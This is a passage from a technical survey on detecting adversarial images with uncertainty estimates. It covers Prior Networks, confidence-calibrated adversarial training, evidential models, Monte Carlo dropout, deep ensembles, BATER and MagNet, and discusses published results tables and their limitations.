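The original training loss was the forward KL divergence, which is the divergence of the target Dirichlet from the network's Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales showed in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) why this loss fails on ambiguous data. Suppose people label a certain kind of digit "1" half the time and "7" half the time. The target Dirichlets then have parameters (101, 1) and (1, 101), and their average has two separate peaks. Forward KL heavily penalises the network for giving low density to any region where the target density is high. A single Dirichlet can cover both peaks only by spreading out, so its precision falls and the ambiguous digit looks like an unfamiliar one.

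Reversing the order of the two distributions in the loss makes the effective target a single Dirichlet whose parameters are the averages of the originals, here (51, 51). This Dirichlet has one narrow peak at equal probabilities, which correctly describes a known ambiguity. On CIFAR-10, the reverse loss cut the classification error from 14.7% to 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network.

This loss also allowed a different treatment of adversarial images. The target's parameter for the correct class was, for example, 101 for clean images but only 2 for adversarial ones. Every other class had a parameter of 1 in both cases. With ten classes, the adversarial target gives the correct class a probability of 18% and each other class 9%. The network learns to classify an adversarial image correctly while assigning it high uncertainty.

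Malinin and Gales trained with one-step FGSM and tested with a stronger iterative attack designed to evade the detector. They optimized the attack to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes without changing the rest of the output, which keeps the entropy the same. After 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, the joint success rate was 0.25 against the Prior Network and 0.5, the maximum, against the other models, including an adversarially trained network and dropout. The Prior Network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the network failed on both datasets.

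A joint success rate of 0.25 is still poor for practical use, because at that threshold the detector also rejects a quarter of all clean images. The researchers claim only that a successful attack takes much more computation, and they tested only L∞ attacks.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, apply a similar idea to an ordinary softmax network. Standard adversarial training asks for a confident, correct prediction everywhere within the budget ε and gives no guidance beyond it. Their method, CCAT, asks for confidence that fades with distance. For an adversarial image with perturbation δ, the training target is

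$$\tilde y = \lambda\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Bigl(1-\min\bigl(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\bigr)\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

where onehot(y) gives the correct class all the probability. With ρ = 10, as in the experiments, λ is 0.35 at a tenth of the budget and 0.001 at half of it. Most of the permitted region therefore has an almost uniform target. The hope is that the network will extend this uncertainty beyond the region it saw in training.

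CCAT also trains against an attack suited to the detector. This attack maximises the probability of any wrong class, whereas the usual attack lowers the probability of the correct class. Half of each training batch is clean images.

The researchers set the threshold so that the detector rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. They ran seven kinds of attack with up to 50 restarts and, for each image, kept the adversarial version with the highest confidence. The table gives the error rates among accepted images for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Models trained with standard adversarial training could also reject images.

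| Attack | SVHN, standard | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L0, 10 | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

CCAT helped most against types of perturbation not used in training. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than standard adversarial training against the L∞ attack used in training, and it gave almost no protection when that attack's budget doubled. Its error on clean CIFAR-10 images before rejection was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for standard adversarial training.

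Testing with only one attack would have made CCAT look far safer than it was. On SVHN, the best single run against CCAT produced an error of 23.6%, while combining all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For standard training, the error rose from 52.1% to 56.0%.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that studies typically don't penalize rejecting an image, even when the perturbation is slight and the classifier could have labelled the image correctly. They propose a larger penalty for rejecting small perturbations than large ones. By that standard, a target that is nearly uniform at half the budget may lead to images being rejected when the perturbation is still too small.

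### Evidential models and independent tests

Evidential deep learning also produces a Dirichlet distribution in one run, but the network is usually trained without examples of unfamiliar data. In the standard construction, described in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025), the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_c for each class c, and α_c = e_c + 1. The uncertainty score, called vacuity, is K/α_0, where K is the number of classes and α_0 is the sum of the α_c. With no evidence, the Dirichlet is flat and vacuity is 1, while for α = (101, 1, 1) vacuity is 0.03. A penalty during training discourages evidence for wrong classes.

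*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), which introduced the method, reported a significant improvement in endurance against adversarial perturbations. Later tests were less favourable. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, compared four Dirichlet-based models:

- PriorNet is a reverse-KL Prior Network, with CIFAR-100 as its unfamiliar data.
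- EvNet is an evidential network.
- DDNet learns to imitate the predictions of an ensemble.
- PostNet estimates how densely the training data cover the region around an input. Three of the paper's five authors had helped to develop it.

The attacks used PGD to change the predicted label without targeting the uncertainty score. That score was differential entropy, which is higher when the Dirichlet distribution is more spread out. The measure of detection was the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial) against recall (the share of adversarial inputs that are flagged). With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, random guessing scores about 50% and the worst possible ranking scores about 31%.

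| L2 budget on CIFAR-10 | PostNet | PriorNet | DDNet | EvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| 1.0 | 32.9% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 46.3% |
| 4.0 | 31.2% | 35.4% | 31.4% | 42.5% |

Larger perturbations were harder to detect, contrary to what the researchers had expected. At the largest budget, PostNet and DDNet assigned higher certainty to nearly all the adversarial images than to the clean ones, which is close to the worst possible ranking. A larger budget lets an attacker push an image further past the decision boundary. On sensor readings, however, where PostNet's density estimates are more accurate, it reached 99.0% at the same budget. Both models detected FGSM better than PGD.

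Kopetzki and colleagues also tried standard adversarial training, which made the predicted labels more robust but did not improve detection for any of the models. This fits the Prior Network results, in which detection improved when the networks were trained to be uncertain on adversarial images.

Pandey and colleagues prove that an evidential model cannot learn from a training image that has zero evidence for every class, because the image produces no gradient. One such model reached about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly 40 percentage points below an ordinary softmax network. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that when evidential methods succeed at practical tasks, they do so despite measuring uncertainty poorly.

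Uncertainty scores from a single prediction can be useful on easy data. In *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an evidential network detected adversarial MNIST digits in a single run with an AUC of 0.892, slightly below dropout with 100 runs (0.927) and an ensemble of five networks (0.933). These results may not carry over to photographs.

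Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, ask whether a classifier is uncertain when it is wrong, whatever the cause. This question suits adversarially trained networks, which classify many attacked images correctly and need not reject those. They compared six existing training methods on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Higher accuracy under attack did not reliably come with better uncertainty scores. Three strong methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images while keeping the error rate among the accepted ones at 5%.

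EV-AT trains an evidential network to give an image and its adversarial version similar Dirichlet parameters. This is nearly the reverse of CCAT, which drives the two predictions apart. EV-AT's accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, was 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best existing compromise. A measure of accepted errors fell from 7.68 to 6.52 (lower is better). AutoAttack tries only to change the label, so these figures do not measure how well EV-AT would resist an attacker who also tries to keep the entropy low.

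## Uncertainty from repeated predictions with dropout and ensembles

We cannot tell from a single prediction whether another network trained on the same data would have predicted something different. Monte Carlo dropout is the way to check that takes the least compute, because it needs only one trained network.

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the program switches off a random selection of units, often half of a layer, so that the network does not depend on particular ones. In normal use all the units are on, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random, so each run gives a slightly different prediction.

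### How a dropout detector works

The detector takes four steps:

1. Run the input through the network T times with dropout on, drawing a new random selection of units each time.
2. Average the T output distributions. The class with the highest average probability is the predicted label.
3. Compute how much the T distributions differ, as mutual information or as the variance of the class probabilities.
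4. Flag the input if this score exceeds a threshold chosen on clean inputs.

Suppose there are two classes, and five passes on one image give "dog" a probability of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The average is 0.7, the variance is 0.044 and the mutual information is 0.101. For another image, the passes give 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98, and the mutual information is only 0.001.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) recommends mutual information over variance, on the grounds that variance peaks near a probability of 0.5 whether or not the passes agree. This is true of the total variance, p̄(1 − p̄), but the variance across passes is zero whenever they agree.

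The main drawback is that the method needs T forward passes instead of one. Published experiments use 15 to 100 passes, and *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) uses 15. If only the last layers use dropout, the program can compute the earlier layers once and repeat the rest, which avoids most of the computation. Too few passes make the score unreliable, so the detector may accept an image near the threshold on one check and reject it on the next. Quadrupling the number of passes halves this random error.

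### Why dropout can stand in for a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights w instead of one fixed set. It starts from a prior distribution, and the training data D turn this into a posterior, p(w|D), which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y\,|\,x,D) = \int p(y\,|\,x,w)\,p(w\,|\,D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y\,|\,x,w_t)$$

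Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, fits q as closely to the posterior as possible, and draws the samples w_t from q. With dropout, a sample from q is the trained weights with those of some random units set to zero. Gal and Ghahramani, who proposed Monte Carlo dropout, proved that ordinary dropout training approximately fits such a q to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to functions. A network trained with dropout can therefore serve as an approximate Bayesian model without further training.

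However, the approximation is crude. "Close" here means that q has a small KL divergence from the posterior. As Smith and Gal point out, this measure heavily penalises q for giving probability to weights that are very improbable under the posterior, but hardly penalises it for leaving out weights that are probable. If several very different sets of weights fit the data equally well, q therefore tends to concentrate around one of them. The dropout versions are then all similar, and their disagreement understates the real uncertainty.

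### Dropout variance on adversarial and noisy images

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, tested dropout on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They ran each image 50 times with a dropout rate of 0.5 in the last layers. Writing ŷ_t for the list of class probabilities from pass t, their score was

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\top}\hat y_t - \Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Bigr)^{\!\top}\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Bigr)$$

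This is the sum of the class variances, which Feinman and colleagues then averaged over the classes.

They attacked only images that the networks classified correctly, using FGSM, JSMA, the L0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack and two versions of BIM. BIM-A stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, far more than it takes to change the label of most images. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 size of the perturbation was 0.48 for BIM-A and 2.14 for BIM-B.

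A detector should not mistake camera noise for an attack, so the researchers also made a noisy copy of each image. For FGSM and BIM, they added Gaussian noise with the same average L2 size as the attack's changes. For JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's attack, they counted the altered pixels and set the same number of randomly chosen pixels to their minimum or maximum value. The table gives the share of adversarial examples with higher uncertainty than the clean original and than the noisy copy.

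| Attack | MNIST, above original | MNIST, above noisy copy | CIFAR-10, above original | CIFAR-10, above noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 79.5% | 74.7% | 68.2% |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 99.5% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| BIM-B | 60.7% | 35.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 98.5% | 96.6% | 92.9% | 88.2% |

Attacks other than BIM-B usually raised the uncertainty, and by more than random noise did. These percentages are not detection rates, because a detector in use receives only the altered image and cannot compare it with the original. An increase from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a success in the table, although both values may be well below any practical threshold.

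### Why attacks that go further look more certain

On CIFAR-10, only 4.0% of BIM-B examples had higher uncertainty than their originals, even though BIM-B altered the images far more than BIM-A. Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, describe a limitation of dropout that would explain this. Switching units off moves the decision boundary only slightly, so the prediction fluctuates for inputs near the boundary but not for inputs deep inside a class, even the wrong one.

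Suppose a classifier has two classes, and dropout raises the winning class's logit lead by 2 in one pass and lowers it by 2 in another.

| Image | Lead without dropout | Probability of the winning class in the two passes | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack stopped just past the boundary | 0.5 | 0.92 and 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Clean | 5 | 0.999 and 0.953 | 0.0005 |
| Attack continued far past the boundary | 10 | 0.99999 and 0.9997 | 0.00000003 |

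The disturbance is the same in all three rows, but it has little effect on the softmax output when the lead is large. The attack that continues ends with a larger lead than the clean image had, so its score is lower. In a real network the disturbance varies from image to image, and on MNIST most BIM-B examples still had higher prediction uncertainty than their originals.

Feinman and colleagues had a second score that did catch BIM-B. It estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the input in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, this density was lower than for the original image in 98.8% of BIM-B examples. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on both scores. It had to separate adversarial examples from a mixture of clean and noisy images, and reached the following AUCs:

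| Data | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini and Wagner | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.722 | 0.811 | 0.954 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.855 |
| SVHN | 0.890 | 0.821 | 0.999 | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.902 |

The overall figures are for the trained combination of scores, not for dropout alone, and the researchers' ROC curves show that each score did worse by itself. The logistic regression was trained on examples of every attack in the test, although the researchers describe the method as oblivious to the attack algorithm. A classifier trained this way can even learn to flag inputs with low uncertainty, which a plain threshold on dropout variance cannot do.

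### Other Bayesian networks and random noise

In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) compared dropout with three other approximations to a Bayesian network, which learn a mean and a spread for the weights. They used MNIST and drew 100 samples for each prediction. They also adapted FGSM to random networks by averaging the predictions of 100 samples before computing the gradient, so the attack targeted the average prediction rather than a single sample's.

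Accuracy fell quickly as the attack grew stronger, while mutual information, predictive entropy and the variation ratio all rose. The same happened when the researchers made the adversarial images on a separate, ordinary network. They concluded that Bayesian networks could be suitable for detection, though they did not build a detector or measure false alarms.

Gaussian noise also raised the uncertainty. At a strength of 0.5, half the brightness range, noise and FGSM produced very similar patterns of uncertainty. Rawat and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks treat adversarial images as lying away from the training data. It is also a problem for a detector, because a score that rises for both cannot distinguish an attack from heavy noise. Some of the networks also made very confident predictions on images of pure noise, so distance from the training data did not guarantee uncertainty.

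Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) object in *Attacking Bayes* that the study used only FGSM, a weak attack, and only MNIST, where many defences that fail on other datasets work. The BIM-B results give this objection some support, since a single FGSM step is unlikely to move an image as far past the decision boundary as repeated steps do.

### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar images

Mutual information should have the advantage of ignoring images that are merely ambiguous. Smith and Gal tested this by blending MNIST digits of different classes in two ways. Averaging the pixels of two digits produces an image like a double exposure, which nobody would write. Averaging their autoencoder codes and decoding the result produces a plausible digit between the two.

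They computed both scores for 3,000 blends halfway between two digits. Predictive entropy was high for both the pixel blends and the autoencoder blends, since their class was unclear. Mutual information was high only for the pixel blends. It stayed roughly constant along the path through the autoencoder, because the training data contained similar digits. A detector that uses mutual information can therefore avoid the false alarms that entropy causes on ambiguous digits. However, neither kind of blend is an attack, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often such a detector would catch one.

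### The cats-and-dogs experiment

For a harder test, Smith and Gal took a ResNet, a deep image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet. They replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and retrained it to distinguish photographs of cats from those of dogs. Each dropout prediction used 20 passes. They attacked it with BIM, MIM and the fast gradient method (FGM), a one-step attack. The detector had to separate the attacked images from both clean photographs and photographs with Gaussian noise.

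| Attack | ε | AUC, entropy without dropout | AUC, entropy with dropout | AUC, mutual information | Labels changed with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 90% |
| MIM | 5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 92% |
| FGM | 5 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 56% |
| BIM | 10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 92% |
| MIM | 10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 91% |
| FGM | 10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 55% |

Under the BIM and MIM attacks, entropy was nearly always lower for the adversarial images than for the clean or noisy ones, but mutual information was usually higher. Smith and Gal suggest that many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network. That would produce high entropy without much disagreement among the repeated predictions.

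Entropy of the mean prediction and mutual information can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders. If two passes give an ordinary photograph probabilities of 0.60 and 0.65 for "cat", and an adversarial photograph 0.999 and 0.90, the ordinary photograph has higher entropy (0.66 versus 0.20) but the adversarial one has higher mutual information (0.034 versus 0.001). This is possible because low entropy limits mutual information but does not force it to zero.

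A detector that flags *low* entropy would have reached an AUC of 0.93 against BIM with ε = 5, far better than mutual information did. But it would have reached only 0.57 against FGM, and it would be useless against an attack that stops at the boundary.

Mutual information was poor at detecting FGM examples, and the attack failed to change the label of nearly half the images. When Smith and Gal removed those failures, the AUC at ε = 5 fell from 0.56 to 0.50, no better than random guessing. They suspect a link between the attack's low success rate and the difficulty of detecting it, but did not investigate further.

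They conclude that dropout makes networks harder to attack, though they do not claim that dropout alone is a convincing defence. Their figures hardly support that conclusion. BIM with ε = 5 changed 90% of the labels with dropout on and 76% with it off. Part of the difference may come from this network's lower accuracy with dropout on.

Feng and colleagues dispute even the result for mutual information. They examined earlier researchers' published code and report that the evidence for detection in Smith and Gal's paper came from implementation errors and disappeared once these were fixed. In their own tests on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, dropout and three other Bayesian methods all failed to detect adversarial examples, even though the attacks aimed only to change the label. Those tests add little about mutual information because they rejected images by predictive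 entropy, which had already done badly on cats and dogs. The re-examination of the code does concern mutual information, and it makes the AUC of 0.73 weak evidence.

### Repeated passes compared with a single pass

Dropout is worth the extra computation only if it detects more adversarial examples than a single pass does. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on four networks, with 9,000 clean images and 9,000 adversarial examples per attack. They used 50 dropout passes for MNIST and 100 for the other data. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool, which looks for a small change that moves an image across the nearest decision boundary. The single-pass score was the margin, the gap between the two highest class probabilities. The table gives the range of AUCs across the four attacks.

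| Network and data | Margin, one pass | Share of passes that differ from the original label | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.82–0.87 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.86–0.92 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.85–0.88 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 0.79–1.00 | 0.77–0.88 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.67–0.72 |

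The margin was the best detector for every attack on every network, with a fiftieth or a hundredth of the computation. Most of the attacks stopped close to the decision boundary, which gave the margin an advantage. On ResNet-20, the average margin was 0.95 for clean images and below 0.1 for each kind of adversarial example. But Zhang and colleagues also constructed adversarial examples with a wide margin and few label changes between passes.

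Mutual information was no better than entropy here, and on ImageNet it was poor. The share of dropout passes whose label differs from the full network's did much better. On ResNet-20, this share was about 7% for clean images and between 83% and 87% for adversarial ones. If dropout scattered the predictions evenly across a boundary between two classes, about half would differ. A perturbation that an attacker fitted to the full network therefore seems to fail on most dropout versions. Mutual information doesn't capture this because it measures only how much the dropout versions disagree with one another, which is low if they all return to the correct label.

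Dropout can also change predictions on clean images too much. On MNIST, about 30% of dropout passes labeled a clean digit differently from the full network, which was 99% accurate. Lowering the dropout rate would reduce these changes, but it would probably also reduce the disagreement that the detector relies on.

### Confident holes and deep ensembles

Smith and Gal also mapped where a dropout network is uncertain. They trained an autoencoder to compress MNIST digits to two numbers, so that every point on a plane corresponds to an image. They decoded points across the plane and computed the dropout network's mutual information for each image. The map looked sensible near the training digits, but further out it had holes where the decoded images were nonsense and the network was still confident. In one hole, the network classified a meaningless shape as a 2. An attacker who moves an image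 into such a hole would escape detection.

Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout's tendency to capture only one of several good solutions. They trained several dropout networks from different random starting weights and pooled their predictions. Their maps showed that even a small ensemble removed some of the holes, but they did not test the ensemble against attacks. They also warn that the ensemble would match the true posterior only if the posterior consisted of separate, equally good solutions and training found each equally often.

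A deep ensemble uses the same idea without dropout. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines its members as networks with the same architecture and training data that differ only in random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training images. The ensemble averages their predictions, and a detector can use their mutual information as its score. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that deep ensembles estimated uncertainty better than approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks, including on unfamiliar data, though the advantage narrows once individual members are well calibrated. These benchmarks covered ordinary and unfamiliar inputs but not attacks.

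*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that ensembles are often impractical for large models because they need so much training and memory. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) still built one for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, repeating the whole training three times. The ensemble classified 82.2% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80.7% for one network. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* uses a less demanding method, training five small classifiers on top of one shared large model. This method has a weakness for detecting attacks, because all five classifiers receive the same internal features and a perturbation that distorts those features may mislead them all in the same way.

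Separate training does not guarantee disagreement either. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that neither dropout nor an ensemble compares an input with the training data. Both detect unfamiliar inputs only if the versions respond to them differently. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), ensembles of graph networks, which process data about connected objects, largely agreed even on shifted data where their errors grew. The paper calls this epistemic collapse and cites earlier reports of it in image classification, mainly for very large models and very large ensembles. If larger models do agree more, the disagreement score would become less useful as models grow.

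Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so they may produce the same agreement in smaller models. An attacker with access to all the ensemble members can also optimise against their average prediction.

### Comparing hidden layers

A random network also produces a range of values inside its hidden layers, which a detector can use instead of the output probabilities. Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, did this in a detector called BATER. Each weight of their network has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and spread, which doubles the number of parameters. For each input, BATER works in four steps:

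1. Run the input through the network four times, with newly drawn weights each time.
2. Collect the values of all units in a chosen hidden layer and treat them as samples from one distribution.
3. Measure how far this distribution lies from that of training images in the predicted class.
4. Repeat this for the other chosen layers and pass the distances to a logistic regression, which decides whether to flag the input.

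The distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance. For two equally large sets of numbers, it is the average gap between values in the same position after sorting both sets, so (0, 1, 3) and (5, 6, 8) are 5 apart. The distance does not depend on how confident the final prediction is. An image may get a confident "car" label while its hidden values look unlike those of real cars.

The researchers tested images that had fooled the network. The attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. Imagenet-sub is a reduced version of ImageNet with 143 classes.

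| Data | Measure | Carlini and Wagner | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUC | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | Detected at 1% false positives | 61% | 88% | 81% |
| Imagenet-sub | AUC | 0.941 | 0.989 | 0.976 |
| Imagenet-sub | Detected at 1% false positives | 15% | 57% | 73% |

These AUCs are much higher than those for mutual information on photographs, but BATER missed most of the Carlini and Wagner examples on Imagenet-sub at a false-positive rate of 1%.

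Random weights greatly improved detection on CIFAR-10. Against PGD, the AUC for individual classes ranged from 0.915 to 0.995 with the Bayesian network, compared with 0.41 to 0.73 with an ordinary network. Li and colleagues offer a proof, based on a linear approximation, that random weights enlarge the difference between clean and attacked outputs. But random weights also spread out the values for clean images, so a larger difference alone does not ensure better detection.

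Raising the confidence setting κ of Carlini and Wagner's attack to 10 or 20 did not help the attacker, and the AUC on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.995 for both values. However, the researchers had chosen different hidden layers for the high-confidence attacks. They also chose layers separately for each type of attack, by checking which ones separated its examples best. On CIFAR-10, BATER used layers 4 and 7 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, layer 7 against FGSM, and layers 39, 42 and 43 against PGD. A defender who does not know which attack to expect cannot choose layers this way, so the results probably overstate how well BATER would work in practice.

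Li and colleagues also designed an attack on BATER. They noticed that PGD examples produced more widely spread hidden values than clean images, so they added a penalty to PGD for large differences between the class scores. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the AUC only from 0.971 to 0.893, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the detection rate fell from 81% to 0.2%. The attack did not optimise against the detector's score directly, because the score's gradient is hard to compute, and an attack that did might work even better.

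### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent results agree with the early successes on simple data. In the 2026 evidential study from the previous section, dropout and an ensemble both detected adversarial MNIST digits well. In *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025), a dropout network trained only on unmanipulated data from LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, was much more uncertain about data containing false points. But the false points were spread evenly over an area instead of optimised to fool the network, so they are closer to the Gaussian noise in Rawat and colleagues' experiment than to BIM-B.

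There is less evidence for photographs and current architectures. *Torch-Uncertainty* used a vision transformer ensemble but did not attack it. *USAD* attacked both ResNets and a vision transformer, and its uncertainty-based tests detected the attacks well, but these tests work on batches of images, 50 at a time in the main experiments. Neither paper shows that dropout or an ensemble can detect a single adversarial photograph. The most direct evidence is still the AUC of about 0.7 for mutual information on MobileNet, from attacks that mostly stopped near the boundary, and the failures that Feng and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

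## Divergence between two predictions that should agree

Dropout and ensembles vary the model while keeping the input fixed. A detector can instead keep the model fixed, alter the input, and check whether the prediction changes. The alteration must undo at least part of the attack, so that an adversarial image gets two different predictions. It must also leave predictions for clean images almost unchanged, or the detector will raise false alarms. If an attack survives the alteration, both predictions are wrong in the same way and the divergence between them is low.

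### MagNet's divergence detector

MagNet, the 2017 defence by Meng and Chen, produces the altered copy with an autoencoder:

1. The defender trains the autoencoder on clean images only, to make each output as close as possible to its input.
2. The autoencoder makes a copy, ae(x), of each new image x.
3. The classifier f predicts class probabilities for the image and for the copy.
4. The detector computes the JSD between f(x) and f(ae(x)), the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their mean, and flags the image if the JSD exceeds a threshold.

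The defender needs no adversarial examples and does not have to retrain the classifier.

MagNet's other detector does not use the classifier at all. It measures the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the image and its copy:

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$$

An autoencoder trained to copy clean images should copy unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is adversarial. But if the perturbation is small, the error may be no larger than for a clean image. Meng added the divergence detector for these cases, after observing that f(x) and f(ae(x)) can differ greatly even when the reconstruction error is small. If the autoencoder removes part of the perturbation, the pixels hardly change, but the logits may change a lot.

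MagNet also includes a repair step, the reformer. If no detector flags an image, the classifier labels the autoencoder's copy instead of the original. Meng states two assumptions behind the whole system:

- Some function can measure how far an input is from the manifold of clean examples.
- Some function can turn an input into one that looks almost the same but lies closer to the manifold.

In *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, a set of slides on MagNet, Meng and Chen add that autoencoders must be able to approximate these functions. Meng takes the good results as evidence for the assumptions, but concedes that the attacks may not have been strong enough. The slides also show the detector with KL divergence instead of JSD.

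The divergence score fits the first assumption only loosely, because it measures how much the autoencoder changes the classifier's prediction, not how far the image is from the manifold. A clean image near a decision boundary may get a high score because of a small copying error. An adversarial image far from the manifold may get a low score if the classifier gives its copy the same wrong label.

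### Why MagNet uses a temperature

The JSD is close to zero when the classifier is very confident in the same class for the image and its copy, even if the autoencoder has greatly reduced that class's lead. MagNet therefore divides the logits by a temperature T above 1 before applying the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the wrong class's logit is higher by 20 for the image and by 10 for the autoencoder's copy. At temperature T = 1, both predictions give the wrong class a probability above 0.9999, and the JSD is about 0.000016 nats. At T = 10, the differences shrink to 2 and 1, the probabilities fall to 0.88 and 0.73, and the JSD rises to 0.018 nats. The predicted label is the same at every temperature.

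The division must come before the softmax, because dividing the output probabilities by 10 and rescaling them to add up to 1 would restore the original values.

A higher temperature is not always better, as three examples show. A negative lead means that the copy gets the correct label.

| Wrong class's lead, image and copy | JSD at T = 1 | JSD at T = 10 | JSD at T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −3 | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
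| 20 and 10 | 0.000016 | 0.018 | 0.0019 |
| 100 and 60 | practically 0 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |

The ranking of the three attacks reverses between T = 1 and T = 40. The values themselves are not directly comparable across columns, because a higher temperature also changes the scores of clean images and the defender sets a separate threshold for each temperature.

When T is much larger than both leads, g₁ and g₂, the softmax is almost linear and the probability of the leading class is about 1/2 + g/(4T). The JSD is then approximately

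$$JSD \approx \frac{(g_1-g_2)^2}{32\,T^2}$$

At a high temperature, the score therefore depends only on how far the lead moved, not on whether the label changed, whereas at T = 1 a label change dominates the score. If an adversarial image has a lead of 100, that lead can move a long way. If the lead is only 1, it may move less than a clean image's lead does through ordinary copying errors, even though the adversarial image's label flips.

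In Meng's experiments with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on CIFAR-10, divergence detectors likewise caught low-confidence examples better at low temperatures and high-confidence ones better at high temperatures. An attacker can choose the confidence, so MagNet runs two of them, at T = 10 and T = 40.

### MagNet's results

On CIFAR-10, MagNet combined these two divergence detectors with one reconstruction-error detector and the reformer. Meng set the thresholds on clean validation images, with a target false-positive rate of 1% for the divergence detectors and 0.5% for the reconstruction-error detector. MagNet rejects an image if any detector flags it.

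The attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet. Meng counted an adversarial image as a success for the defence if MagNet rejected it or classified it correctly.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Correct without MagNet | Correct or rejected with MagNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞, ε = 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| FGSM, L∞, ε = 0.05 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
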